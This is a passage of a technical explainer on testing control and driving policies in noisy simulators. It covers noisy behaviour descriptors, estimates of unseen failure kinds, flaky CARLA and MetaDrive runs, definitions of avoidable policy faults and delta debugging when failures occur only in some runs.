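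To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 1,000 test inputs have the same true average behaviour, at the centre of one cell in a 50 by 50 grid. Both numbers in a descriptor range from 0 to 1, so each cell is 0.02 wide. Each number varies between runs with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the tester places each input in the grid by the average of its runs.

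| Runs per input | Standard error of each number | Chance that an input lands in the right cell | Cells filled by the 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6% | about 380 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 6% | about 76 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 47% | about 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 99.7% | about 3 |

Each input should occupy only one cell. The standard error is still wider than a cell after ten runs, and half a cell wide after 100. A hundred runs would give a usable estimate of an input's failure rate, but more than half the inputs would still be in the wrong cell.

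Under the same assumptions, with a fixed budget of 5,000 runs, 5,000 inputs run once each would fill about 640 cells, 500 inputs run ten times each about 65, and 50 inputs run 100 times each about eight. The tester could easily conclude that repetition had destroyed nearly all the variety, though there was only ever one kind of behaviour. In a real campaign, repetition does lose some variety because the tester tries fewer inputs, and the tester cannot distinguish this loss from the removal of noise using the cell count alone.

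The example is an extreme case. If the true behaviours fill most of the grid, noise can add few new cells. Wider cells also reduce the effect of noise, but they merge behaviours that differ. With cells 0.1 wide, ten runs would put about 79 per cent of the inputs in the right cell, provided each input's true behaviour lies at the centre of its cell.

Averaging is also misleading when an input leads to two distinct behaviours. Suppose a push makes the lander come down far to the left, at position 0.2, in half its runs and far to the right, at 0.8, in the other half. The average position is 0.5, the middle of the pad, where the lander never comes down, and more runs only make that estimate more precise. Flageat and Cully note that taking the median of each number separately can go wrong in the same way, because it may combine a typical position from one behaviour with a typical speed from another.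 The tester could instead describe the input by the run most similar to all the others, since that run actually occurred, or list every cell the runs visited and how often.

Averaging also mixes crashes with safe landings, which is a problem for a tester who cares about failures. Describing only the failing runs avoids this but requires many more runs. In the grid example, reducing the standard error to half a cell takes 100 failing runs, or about 1,000 runs in total if the input fails one time in ten.

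Logging each failing run as a separate event avoids averages altogether, and the number of kinds then grows with the number of runs. If a run of some input fails in way k with probability q_k, the expected number of different failures after n runs is

Σ [1 − (1 − q_k)ⁿ].

Suppose a push makes the lander tip over in 20 per cent of runs, fly off the screen in 2 per cent and hit a ridge in 0.2 per cent. On average, ten runs reveal 1.1 of these three kinds of failure, 100 runs reveal 2.0, and 1,000 runs reveal 2.9. This growth is real if the tester can reliably tell the three apart. If noise in the descriptor spreads one kind of crash over many cells, the number of cells will also grow.

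### Checking an archive by running it again

Researchers who evolve robot controllers reduce false variety by building a corrected archive. After the search, they rerun every controller in the archive many times, recalculate its behaviour and score, and place it in an empty grid. Controllers that occupied separate cells by luck then tend to fall into the same cell, which keeps only the best one. The researchers count filled cells and compare methods on this new grid.

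Flageat and Cully report that earlier work had used the average of 50 new runs per cell, an arbitrary number. To find a better one, they ran MAP-Elites ten times on each of their tasks, then ran every controller in the final archives 16,384 times. Two separate sets of that size gave almost the same result, so they treated it as the true value. They then tried smaller numbers of runs and found that the error levelled off beyond 512. Averages and medians did about equally well, and they chose the median of 512 runs.

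In the grid example above, averaging over 50 runs would put about 27 per cent of the inputs in the right cell, while averaging over 512 would put about 95 per cent there.

The correction requires many extra runs. Flageat and Cully do not count these as part of the search, because they use them only for evaluation. In policy testing, correcting a full grid of 2,500 cells would take 125,000 runs at 50 per cell and 1.28 million at 512, after a campaign of only 5,000 runs. A tester could instead pick 100 stored inputs at random and run each 50 times. This would show roughly how far the stored behaviours are from those seen in repeated runs and how many of the stored failures happen often, though it would not produce a clean map.

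Correcting the archive also can't recover candidates that the search discarded. MAP-Elites tends to keep the least repeatable candidates, because a controller whose behaviour varies widely between runs has many chances to land in an empty cell. Flageat and Cully attribute this observation to Engebraaten and colleagues. In policy testing, the equivalent would be an input whose runs differ widely. Its mutated copies would land across the grid and could fill many cells with what is really one test.

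Flageat and Cully's methods for re-testing the archive during the search favoured more repeatable controllers on the two tasks where controllers differed in repeatability, a walker and a four-legged "ant". Running every new candidate a fixed number of times did not clearly do so. It also produced smaller archives on the ant and a six-legged robot, even after correction, which fits the researchers' view that averaging rejects unsteady early controllers too soon. Repetition can therefore reduce real variety as well as false variety, depending on where in the search the tester uses the extra runs.

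### Measuring behaviour without a hand-made grid

Some recent methods build the descriptor automatically. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives earlier steps more weight. AutoQD estimates this distribution from multiple runs, converts it into a long list of numbers so that similar distributions get similar lists, and compresses the list into a short descriptor. *Diversity Through Occupancy Measure* (2025) uses the same distribution to place policies in a MAP-Elites archive. Both methods are used to find varied policies, but a tester could summarise the runs of a single test input in the same way.

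An automatic descriptor still needs repeated runs. A result in AutoQD's appendix limits the chance that the estimated list, before compression, is at least a distance r from its true value after n runs:

Pr(error ≥ r) ≤ 2 · exp(−n r² / 16).

No list is longer than √2, or about 1.4, on this scale. The formula requires about 5,900 runs to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, and four times as many to halve that error. This is a worst case, and far fewer runs will often be enough when the runs resemble one another. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis acknowledge that highly random environments may need many runs per policy, which leaves fewer for the search.

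They also measure variety with the Vendi score, from earlier work, which does not require dividing behaviour into cells. It compares every pair in a collection and gives an effective number of different members. If 100 failures form two equal groups, with identical members within each group and nothing in common between the groups, the score is 2. If one group has 90 failures and the other ten, it is about 1.4. Unlike a cell count, the score rises only slightly when a tester adds a single odd failure to a large, uniform collection.

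In AutoQD's tests on Bipedal Walker, a search that used hand-designed descriptors produced a collection with a Vendi score of 1.6, compared with 12.2 for AutoQD. The comparison may favour AutoQD, because the score rests on the same type of behaviour summary that guides AutoQD's search. It still shows that a collection built to vary along two hand-picked dimensions may contain little variety by another reasonable standard. Noise can also raise the Vendi score, because behaviour estimates from a few random runs differ more than the behaviours themselves.

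### Estimating how many kinds of failure are still unseen

Even an accurate count of the kinds of failure includes only those that have already occurred. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a sample of animals, and Marcel Böhme has applied their methods to software testing.

Suppose random testing of a policy has produced 100 failures, which a tester sorts into eight kinds containing 60, 25, 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 failures. The kinds seen only once or twice provide most of the information about the kinds not yet seen. Let f₁ be the number of kinds seen exactly once, here 3, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, here 2.

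The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind as

f₁ / N,

where N is the number of failures. In the example it is 3 per cent. The reasoning is that if the tester sets aside one of the 100 failures at random, there is a 3 per cent chance that the other 99 include nothing of its kind. The next failure should be about as likely to be new.

The Chao1 method estimates the total number of kinds as

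S + f₁² / (2 f₂),

where S is the number already seen. Here it gives 8 + 9/4, or about ten, so at least two kinds are probably still missing. To see where the formula comes from, suppose that kind i appears λᵢ times on average in a sample of this size, and that its count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. The expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then

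Σ e^(−λᵢ), Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ) and Σ λᵢ² e^(−λᵢ) / 2.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the first sum times twice the last. The expected number of unseen kinds is therefore at least f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ take their expected values. Chao1 estimates this lower bound. A policy may have hundreds of kinds of failure so rare that few or none of them appear in the sample.

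The same counts allow a fair comparison between campaigns of different sizes. If kind i occurred Nᵢ times among N failures, a random subset of m failures contains on average

Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, m) / C(N, m)]

kinds, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ecologists call this rarefaction. In the example, a random half of the failures would contain six kinds on average. A rival method that found six kinds in 50 failures would therefore have matched this variety, although the raw counts are eight and six.

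These estimates assume that failures are independent draws from the same source, which is true of random testing with fresh seeds but not of guided search. Some guided searches mutate inputs that have already failed, so they produce many failures of the same kind. Others, like Novelty Search, steer away from what they have already found. In both cases, the number of rare kinds found depends on the search rules as well as the policy. A tester can set aside part of the budget for random tests and apply the estimates only to those.

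Repeated runs of one input violate the assumption too. Suppose a single unusual push sends the lander into a ridge in six of its 20 runs. That kind of failure now has a count of six and no longer looks rare, though only one push has produced it. The tester should count the inputs that produced each kind, not the runs. Chao2, a version of the method, uses the number of kinds found on exactly one input and on exactly two to estimate what new inputs might reveal. Extra runs of the old inputs can reveal only the failures that those inputs can cause.

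Finally, the tester must sort failures correctly, and noisy descriptors do the most harm here. If noise moves two of the 60 most common failures into cells of their own, the tester sees ten kinds, five of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate rises from 3 to 5 per cent, and the Chao1 estimate from about ten kinds to about 16. The Good–Turing estimate can also be too low. It is zero when every observed kind has appeared at least twice, but a kind that makes up 1 per cent of all failures has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100.

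## What if the simulator cannot be made deterministic?

Fixing the seed repeats a run exactly only if the rest of the simulator is deterministic, and some widely used simulators are not. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, the same policy on the same route can cross a junction safely in one run and hit a car in the next. The tester then gets stochastic execution without choosing it and has no record of the random events to replay. Betten and colleagues define a test case as a starting state and a random key, but in such a simulator the same test case can pass in one run and fail in another.

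### Where the variation comes from

A driving simulator usually moves the vehicles, controls the traffic, draws the camera images and delivers the sensor readings in parallel threads, and the order in which these jobs finish depends on what else the computer is doing. If the traffic code reads a car's position just before the physics code updates it in one run and just after in another, the traffic may react differently. Many simulators have a synchronous mode, which advances the world one small step at a time and does the jobs in a set order. But Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, note that bugs can still cause variation. In CARLA 0.9.10.1, for example, the collision sensor could report several collisions in one frame.

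Thread timing can also change the order of arithmetic and therefore the rounding, as in the IsaacGym simulator, so the forces on a car may add up to slightly different totals. Runs can differ too if the simulator ties the length of its physics steps to the real clock, because a busy computer may then take longer steps. Suppose a simple simulator drops a ball and updates its speed and then its position at each step. After one second, the ball has fallen 5.15 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds and 5.40 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds.

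Camera images can differ too. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, noticed that both CARLA and BeamNG, another driving simulator, add random noise to every frame. Finally, messages between programs can arrive late. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a wheeled robot, simulated in Gazebo, whose software components communicate through a messaging system called the Robot Operating System. If a message is delayed, a policy may act on an older image. At 20 metres per second and 20 frames per second, a car travels one metre during a one-frame delay.

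### How a small difference grows

Repeated runs often differ only slightly at first. According to Osikowicz and colleagues, a study by Chance and colleagues repeated six scenarios at a T-junction in CARLA and found that the paths of vehicles and pedestrians differed by centimetres. Whether such a difference matters depends on how the policy and the traffic react to it.

As an illustration, let dₜ be the distance between a car's positions in two runs at step t, and suppose that

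dₜ₊₁ = k · dₜ.

If k is 0.95, the policy steers both runs back towards the same path and the difference between them shrinks towards zero. If k is 1.05, a difference of one millimetre grows to a metre in 142 steps, or about seven seconds at 20 steps per second. Lane keeping on an empty road normally has a k below 1, because the policy corrects small errors.

A small difference between runs can grow much faster when the policy must choose between two actions. In one of the CARLA scenarios that Osikowicz and colleagues replayed, the policy's car met a red car at a four-way stop. In one run the policy's car got through safely, in another it hit the red car, in a third neither car could move, and in a fourth it got stuck, tried to drive on and hit both the red car and a motorcycle. They suspect that slight differences in the vehicles' positions led to these outcomes.

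### How often CARLA and MetaDrive vary

In the 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues measured how common this is. They cut 25 long CARLA routes into 128 scenarios and ran each one ten times with TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and laser readings. For each run, they counted the violations of eight safety requirements, such as not hitting other vehicles and not running red lights. They called a scenario potentially flaky if any of these counts differed between runs, and 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3 per cent) met this definition.

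In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, none of 200 scenarios was flaky in tests of a small network trained by reinforcement learning. At first, MetaDrive did not set up its world properly when it ran several scenarios in a row, but explicitly re-initialising the simulator before each scenario fixed this.

In a 2026 follow-up, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that 96 of 220 CARLA scenarios were flaky, or 43.6 per cent. They again ran each scenario ten times, so extra repeats do not explain the increase. The difference is also larger than chance would usually produce with this many scenarios. But they changed several things at once:

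| | 2025 study | 2026 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA version | 0.9.10.1 | 0.9.15 |
| Scenarios | 128 sections of long routes, about 5 minutes each to run | 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous event |
| Maps | 3 | 12 |
| Requirements | 8 | The same 8 and several more, including keeping up with traffic |
| Flaky in CARLA | 31.3% | 43.6% |
| Flaky in MetaDrive | 0 of 200 | 3 of 1,000 |

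The added requirement to keep up with traffic probably accounts for part of the increase, because its counts varied more between runs than those of any other requirement. The dangerous events may also contribute, since they force the policy into close encounters. The two figures therefore do not show that CARLA became less repeatable. The flaky rates in MetaDrive are compatible, because if 0.3 per cent of scenarios are flaky, a sample of 200 has a 55 per cent chance of containing none.

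Both percentages probably overstate how often the verdict changes. If a car collides once in each of five runs and twice in each of the other five, it fails every time, but the studies count the scenario as flaky. In the 2025 study's most variable scenario, a software bug made the car drive through a street barrier in every run. The driving looked the same each time, but the oracle's collision count, reported by CARLA, ranged from zero to five.

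Ten runs will usually miss a change that occurs in 1 per cent of runs. Even 10,000 runs per test can miss some rare flaky tests, according to *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025).

### Where the runs begin to differ

The follow-up also compared runs step by step. Osikowicz and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair of corresponding observations or actions from 0 to 1 and multiplied the scores together as the run went on. In CARLA, the product fell below 10 per cent after 12 simulated seconds, while in MetaDrive it was still 95.4 per cent after 120 seconds.

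The CARLA figure makes the runs look more different than they were. Twelve seconds at 20 steps per second give 480 comparisons, so a product of 10 per cent corresponds to an average similarity of about 99.5 per cent. The product also can't rise again if the runs come back together. All 220 CARLA scenarios varied at this level, but 124 of them gave the same violation counts in all ten runs.

In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs first differed within the first three observations. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the way the simulator sets up a scenario. However, a difference that first appears in the second or third observation could also come from the first physics steps or from sensor noise. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 scenarios varied, and in nine of these the policy's action differed before any observation did. The researchers also suggest more general causes in both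 studies, such as thread timing and rounding, but did not test them separately.

They did not test their proposed mitigation either. It has four steps: accept that the simulator may be flaky, use its latest version and check it for determinism, measure the flakiness, and then repeat tests and compare the results statistically. They recommend measuring flakiness on at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. That sample is large enough to reveal a problem on the scale of CARLA's, but at MetaDrive's rate of 0.3 per cent, it would have a 91 per cent chance of containing no flaky scenarios.

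### What flakiness does to a random search

Amini and colleagues (2024) studied how flakiness affects a search for failures. They ran all five of their set-ups in synchronous mode and fixed the seeds where the simulators allowed it. They generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up, or 100 for the slow Transfuser, and ran each test ten times.

Each run received a score for every requirement, such as the smallest distance to another car. If a test's scores are f₁ to f₁₀, its soft flakiness is

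max(f₁, …, f₁₀) − min(f₁, …, f₁₀).

A test is hard flaky if some of its scores meet the requirement and others do not. This is what "flaky test" usually means. The table shows the share of hard flaky tests.

| Simulator and driving system | Staying in lane | Distance from cars | Distance from objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
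| CARLA, Pylot (several networks and a conventional controller) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one network) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, town with traffic | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

The two BeamNG set-ups use the same simulator and driver, so the large gap in lane keeping must come mainly from the traffic and the more complicated roads. The Pylot and Transfuser set-ups differ mainly in the driving system. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot's conventional controller corrects small errors in its networks' outputs, whereas Transfuser's single network passes such errors straight to the steering.

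Soft flakiness was more common but is harder to interpret. A test counted as noticeably flaky if its scores varied by more than 5 per cent of the largest variation seen for that requirement. By this measure, 98 of the 100 Transfuser tests were flaky in how close the car came to its destination, but those scores covered a range of only 0.08, and none of the verdicts changed.

The researchers then compared two random searches, each of which tried 50 inputs in each of 20 repetitions, or 1,000 inputs in total. One ran each input once, and the other ran each input ten times and kept the worst score. With Pylot, single runs found 19 inputs on which the car came too close to another car, and ten runs found 66. In the BeamNG town, the numbers were 240 and 669 for leaving the lane, but 712 and 744 for coming too close to another car. The totals for CARLA's autopilot are harder to accept, because they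 show no failures with single runs and 645 with ten for distance from other cars, although only 66 of 1,000 tests had changed verdict on that requirement.

These results show how many risky inputs a single run can miss, but the second search used ten times as many runs. Running 10,000 different inputs once each would produce about 190 failures at Pylot's single-run rate, compared with the 66 found by running 1,000 inputs ten times each.

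### Predicting which tests need reruns

To save runs, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which tests are flaky. The first classifier uses the test's settings and the scores from one run. If it predicts the test is stable, the search moves on to another input. Otherwise, the search reruns the test, and a second classifier uses the difference between the scores so far to decide whether to run it again, up to a total of ten runs.

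The single-run classifiers found 76 to 93 per cent of the flaky tests, depending on the set-up, and at least 89 per cent of their flaky predictions were correct. Running a test twice and checking whether its scores differed noticeably found only 37 to 71 per cent. In the searches, the classifiers cut the number of runs from 10,000 to about 3,600 to 4,400. The worst scores these searches found were worse than those from searches with single runs, but not as bad as those from searches with ten runs.

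The savings do not include the runs used to train the classifier. The researchers labelled the training data by running 1,000 tests ten times in each set-up, and they expect that a classifier trained for one simulator or driving system may not work for another. Since one set of 20 searches saved roughly 6,000 runs, a tester would need about two such sets to offset the 10,000 runs used for labelling.

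### Checking failures in other simulators

Another approach is to look for failures that occur in more than one simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, present a search called MultiSim, which runs each test in two simulators. They applied it to three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. The test inputs are roads, and a run fails if the car strays more than 2.2 metres from the centre of the lane. The search favours roads on which:

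- the car strays far from the centre in both simulators
- the two simulators give similar results
- the shape differs from roads already tried

The researchers then ran a sample of the failures five times each in a third simulator and called a failure valid only if all five runs failed. On average, 70 per cent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65 per cent for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then swaps the tests, and 47 per cent for searches in one simulator.

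Part of MultiSim's advantage over single simulators may come from how the failures were validated. Sorokin and colleagues checked MultiSim's failures with five runs in one further simulator, but checked single-simulator failures with five runs in each of two, and every run had to fail. A road that causes failure in 90 per cent of runs in every simulator would pass the five-run check 59 per cent of the time and the ten-run check only 35 per cent of the time.

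The choice of simulators also mattered. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99 per cent of the failures were valid for one network but only about 26 per cent for another, whose share was much higher with BeamNG and Udacity. Simulators can also disagree for reasons other than flakiness. The researchers noticed that the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as in the other two, which would produce a consistent difference even if every simulator were repeatable. Agreement between simulators does not prove that a failure would happen on a real road. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both use the Unity game engine and treat cars as rigid bodies, so they may share inaccuracies.

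Ensembles are therefore useful for finding severe failures that don't depend on one simulator's quirks, but unsuitable for finding rare ones. An input that causes failure in half of its runs has only a 3 per cent chance of failing five times in a row.

### Should testers discard flaky tests?

Some researchers leave flaky tests out. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, discarded the 1 to 5 per cent of their tests that were flaky. They were building a data set to train a program that predicts whether a test will pass, and a flaky test has no single correct label. But flaky tests may be the hardest to predict, so removing them could make the predictions look slightly more accurate.

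Discarding flaky tests is riskier when the aim is to find failures, because flaky inputs are often close to the limit of what the policy can handle. Suppose a car's clearance from an obstacle varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If the average clearance is 20 centimetres, the car almost never crashes. If the average is 5 centimetres, it crashes in 16 per cent of runs, and ten runs have an 82 per cent chance of including both a crash and a pass. A tester who discards flaky tests would usually remove the second input and keep the first.

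Excluding inputs that both pass and fail can have a large effect on a failure rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs with three levels of risk, 5.3 per cent of all runs fail. After ten runs of each input, about 164 inputs would have both passed and failed. Excluding them would lower the failure rate to 2.4 per cent.

The results of Amini and colleagues include a more extreme case. In the BeamNG town, the number of inputs that failed at least once equals the number of hard flaky tests for each of the four requirements. If these are the same tests, as seems likely from the matching totals, no input failed every time, and discarding flaky tests would have removed every failure. Sorokin and colleagues provide indirect evidence about where unstable inputs lie. Their classifier, trained to predict disagreements between simulators, placed them between the groups of roads that passed and those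 that failed.

The case for discarding is that some flakiness has nothing to do with the policy. *SensoDat* (2024), a data set of simulated drives, points out that the test code alone may cause it. The varying collision counts at the street barrier in CARLA are an example. Even when the driving itself varies, thread timing on the tester's computer does not model real traffic, so a crash in three runs out of ten does not mean a 30 per cent chance of crashing on the road.

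To see how common such cases are, Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA. Only one was physically impossible, with the streets disappearing and the car no longer on the ground. In 11, a vehicle behaved erratically, for example by spinning round. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with different outcomes, such as a collision in some runs but not in others. Amini and colleagues would exclude only the impossible case, but they attribute the erratic behaviour to the simulator, specifically to CARLA's own autopilot, so we can learn little about any other policy from those 11 cases.

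This evidence supports removing individual runs that break the laws of physics or that the oracle has misread, but keeping their inputs. If a policy crashes because another car is a few centimetres further forward, the crash is relevant whatever moved the car, since real traffic varies by far more. When there are too many flaky tests to inspect, the tester can watch a random sample and publish the failure rate with and without the flaky tests.

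## When a failure occurs only in some runs, is the policy at fault, and can it be reproduced?

A policy that crashes in three runs out of ten may be making a bad decision, or it may face a situation that no policy could survive every time. Telling these apart requires knowing how well the best possible policy would have done from the same point, which the tester rarely knows.

### Could another policy have done better?

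Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy* (2022), count a state as a bug in a policy only if some other policy would do better from there. They studied planning puzzles without randomness, in which a single run shows whether the policy reaches its goal. The distinction between a failure and a bug matters most when a wrong move can make the goal permanently unreachable. In two such puzzles, Matching Blocksworld and Floortile, they generated test states by short random walks. On average, only 1.1 and 4.6 per cent, respectively, of the states on which the policy failed were solvable.

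To show that a failure was avoidable, a tester has to find a better solution. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that bounds on the best possible result cannot replace this step. One of their tests tries every sequence of up to two actions and then hands control back to the policy. If the policy then reaches the goal, the original failure was avoidable. Every failure was avoidable in two of the tasks, Transport and VisitAll, but the test confirmed 98 per cent of them in Transport and 20 per cent in VisitAll, so a failure that it doesn't confirm may still be the policy's fault.

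Random outcomes make the comparison one of probabilities. Let p_π(s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and p\*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve there. Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), call s a bug if

p_π(s) > p\*(s).

By this definition, a policy that fails in half its runs has no bug if every other policy would fail at least as often. They also define a seed-bug, which is quicker to check, as a failure of π under a seed with which another policy would succeed. A seed-bug is not always a bug, because the decision that failed under this seed may be the best one under most others.

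Eniser and colleagues find bugs without knowing the best policy by comparing how a policy does in each situation and in a slightly harder version of it. In Highway, a two-lane driving game, they add a car. If the policy crashes in the original situation but gets through with the extra car, the crash was avoidable, because the same driving would have worked on the emptier road. They raise the ground for the lander and make the terrain rougher for the walker.

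In Lunar Lander, they also searched for alternatives to the policy's failed runs and found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. Of the seed-bugs their method reported there, 98 per cent were also bugs according to failure rates estimated from 50 runs of each version.

Their slower oracle, which looks for bugs directly, is more exposed to chance. It estimates the failure rate on the test state from 50 runs, does the same for up to 500 harder versions, and reports a bug as soon as one of these has a lower rate. Suppose the policy fails in 10 per cent of runs on the test state and on every harder version. At least one of the 500 harder versions then has a 92 per cent chance of showing no failures in its 50 runs, so the oracle would nearly always report a bug by luck. In Highway, where an exact calculation was possible, the oracle reported 553 bugs on average and the exact method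 589. The totals are close, but they don't show whether the two methods reported bugs in the same states.

### Finding the decision that gave up safety

Knowing that a state is a bug does not identify the wrong decision. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier counts as a bug too, because a better policy could still have avoided the crash from there. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, give this example and propose a narrower definition for tasks with random outcomes:

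- A state is safe if some policy can avoid danger from there under every possible outcome.
- A fault is a decision, made in a safe state, that has at least one possible outcome from which no policy can guarantee safety.

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a bridge and a road. A slip on either is fatal whatever the robot does next, and slips on the two routes are independent. The policy always takes the bridge. The table applies the three definitions to different levels of risk.

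| Chance of a slip | Is the fork a bug (p_π > p\*)? | Is taking the bridge a fault? | Share of falls that are seed-bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 10%, road 0% | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Bridge 10%, road 0.1% | Yes | No | 99.9% |
| Bridge 0.1%, road 10% | No | No | 90% |

In the second row, the bridge is a hundred times as dangerous as the road, but neither route guarantees safety, so the fork is not a safe state and the policy is not at fault under the definition. In the third row, the policy takes the better route, yet nine out of ten of its rare falls are seed-bugs because the road would have been clear under the same random draws.

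The answer also changes if the robot may wait at the fork forever. Waiting guarantees safety, so taking the bridge becomes a fault in all three rows. Jain and colleagues deliberately leave reaching the goal out of the safety test, but this means a risk that any useful policy has to take can count as a fault.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find a run in which the policy reaches danger.
2. Work backwards along the run and check whether each state is safe.
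3. Report every decision that could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

The second step needs a search over alternative policies. TarjanSafe, the best method overall, tries the available actions in turn. It accepts an action only if every possible outcome leads to a state that is also safe, which it checks in the same way. A loop that never reaches a failure counts as safe, and the method finds such loops with Robert Tarjan's algorithm. It stores each answer to reuse on earlier states of the run. The researchers also adapted LRTDP, a planning algorithm that repeatedly updates estimates of the worst possible result. LRTDP was usually slower but slightly better at proving that the hardest states were unsafe.

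Jain and colleagues tested small neural networks on tasks such as sliding-tile puzzles, driving a truck along a line and balancing a pole. Checking a single state usually took a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the dangerous runs, and almost always exactly one. A run can contain several if the policy takes a risk, gets lucky and then takes another. Any run that starts in a safe state and ends in danger must contain a fault, because at some step it crosses from safe to unsafe. So in the remaining 14 per cent, either the run began in a state where no policy could guarantee safety, or the search did not finish.

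They also limited the search to policies that change at most one or two decisions per run. If one change is enough, a developer knows that a single correction would make the policy safe from that state. But the limited search missed a considerable share of the avoidable failures, for example because a safe alternative may have to keep circling and each lap uses up another change.

TarjanSafe needs a formal model that lists every possible outcome of every action. The method of Eniser and colleagues needs only a simulator whose state and seed the tester can set, but someone has to design the harder versions by hand.

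### Checking with a second policy

The validity check of Kang and colleagues requires only a second policy that completes the task on which the first one crashed, not a model or a hand-made comparison. Their second policies for Mountain Car and Bipedal Walker never failed in random tests, but the one for CARLA did.

If the environment adds no randomness, a success by the second policy proves that the crash was avoidable. This applies to Mountain Car, and to Bipedal Walker once the tester has fixed the terrain and the forces in the robot's joints at the start. In CARLA, however, one policy may meet a motorcycle at a junction that is empty when the other arrives.

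Suppose the tested policy fails on an input with probability p and the second policy with probability q. If each runs once, independently, the check counts the input with probability

p(1 − q).

If the lowest possible failure rate on an input is 50 per cent, and both policies achieve it, the check still blames the tested policy for 25 per cent of such inputs. It can also miss real faults. If the tested policy always fails and the second fails in 30 per cent of runs, the check discards the input 30 per cent of the time, although most of the failures are avoidable. The second policy's failure rate on random tests does not show how often this happens, because a search for failures favours difficult inputs.

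Repeating the check makes the first error more likely if the rule stays the same. If both policies fail on an input half the time, then in ten runs of each there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the tested policy fails at least once and the second policy succeeds at least once.

The tester should compare failure rates instead, using new runs that were not used to select the input. Since p\* can't be higher than q, a policy that fails more often than the second policy also fails more often than necessary. If the rates are 30 and 10 per cent, at least 20 percentage points of the risk are avoidable. Equal rates don't show whether the policy is at fault, because both policies may have the same weakness.

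### Shrinking an input that fails only sometimes

Even when the policy is at fault, the failure may come at the end of a long run, most of which is unrelated to the failure. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt introduced, automatically shortens the input that causes a failure. It splits the input into parts, then tests each part alone and the input without that part. If a smaller version still causes the failure, it becomes the new input. Otherwise, the algorithm tries smaller parts. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear.

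*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* illustrates a simplified version of its algorithm with a wheeled robot that passes 17 waypoints before it leaves the track. The algorithm starts the robot at waypoint 9 and the failure persists, so it tries waypoint 13, and the robot fails again. The robot stays on the track when it starts at waypoint 15, so the algorithm goes back to waypoint 14, where the failure recurs. A developer now has to examine four waypoints instead of 17.

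Each of these decisions relies on one run, which is unsafe if the failure is random. Suppose every shortened version still contains the cause and fails in 80 per cent of runs. The chance that five tests in a row all fail is only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Otherwise, at least one test passes, and the algorithm keeps something it could have removed. The algorithm can also remove the original cause if the shortened version fails for another reason, and it then continues with a different problem.

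The paper therefore replaces the single run with a statistical comparison. The researchers first run the original input 30 times, group its failures by their characteristics and select the most common group as the target. They then run each shortened version 30 times and accept it if it meets two conditions:

- The odds of the target failure on the original input, divided by the odds on the shortened one, are at most 1.68.
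- A Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of values by rank, finds no significant difference between the characteristics of the target failures, such as where the robot left the track.

If the original produces the target failure in 15 of 30 runs, a shortened version must produce it in at least 12. A version whose true failure rate is also 50 per cent has a 10 per cent chance of being rejected. The test has no upper limit, so a version that fails more often than the original can also pass.

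The second condition is weak when failures are rare, because failing to detect a difference counts as a match. If each input has produced only three target failures, the exact Mann–Whitney test can't give a p-value below 0.1, so it can't reject the shortened version at the 5 per cent level, however different its failures look. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison has limited power when there are few failures.

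They compare three algorithms, including a baseline that runs every shortened version 30 times and an optimised algorithm that starts with a single run of each version. If that run produces a failure resembling the target, the optimised algorithm provisionally accepts the version and continues shortening. Otherwise, it does the full 30 runs and returns to an earlier version if necessary. It also validates the final result with 30 runs. If five versions in a row pass on their single run, the optimised algorithm takes 35 runs, including the final validation, compared with 150 for the baseline.

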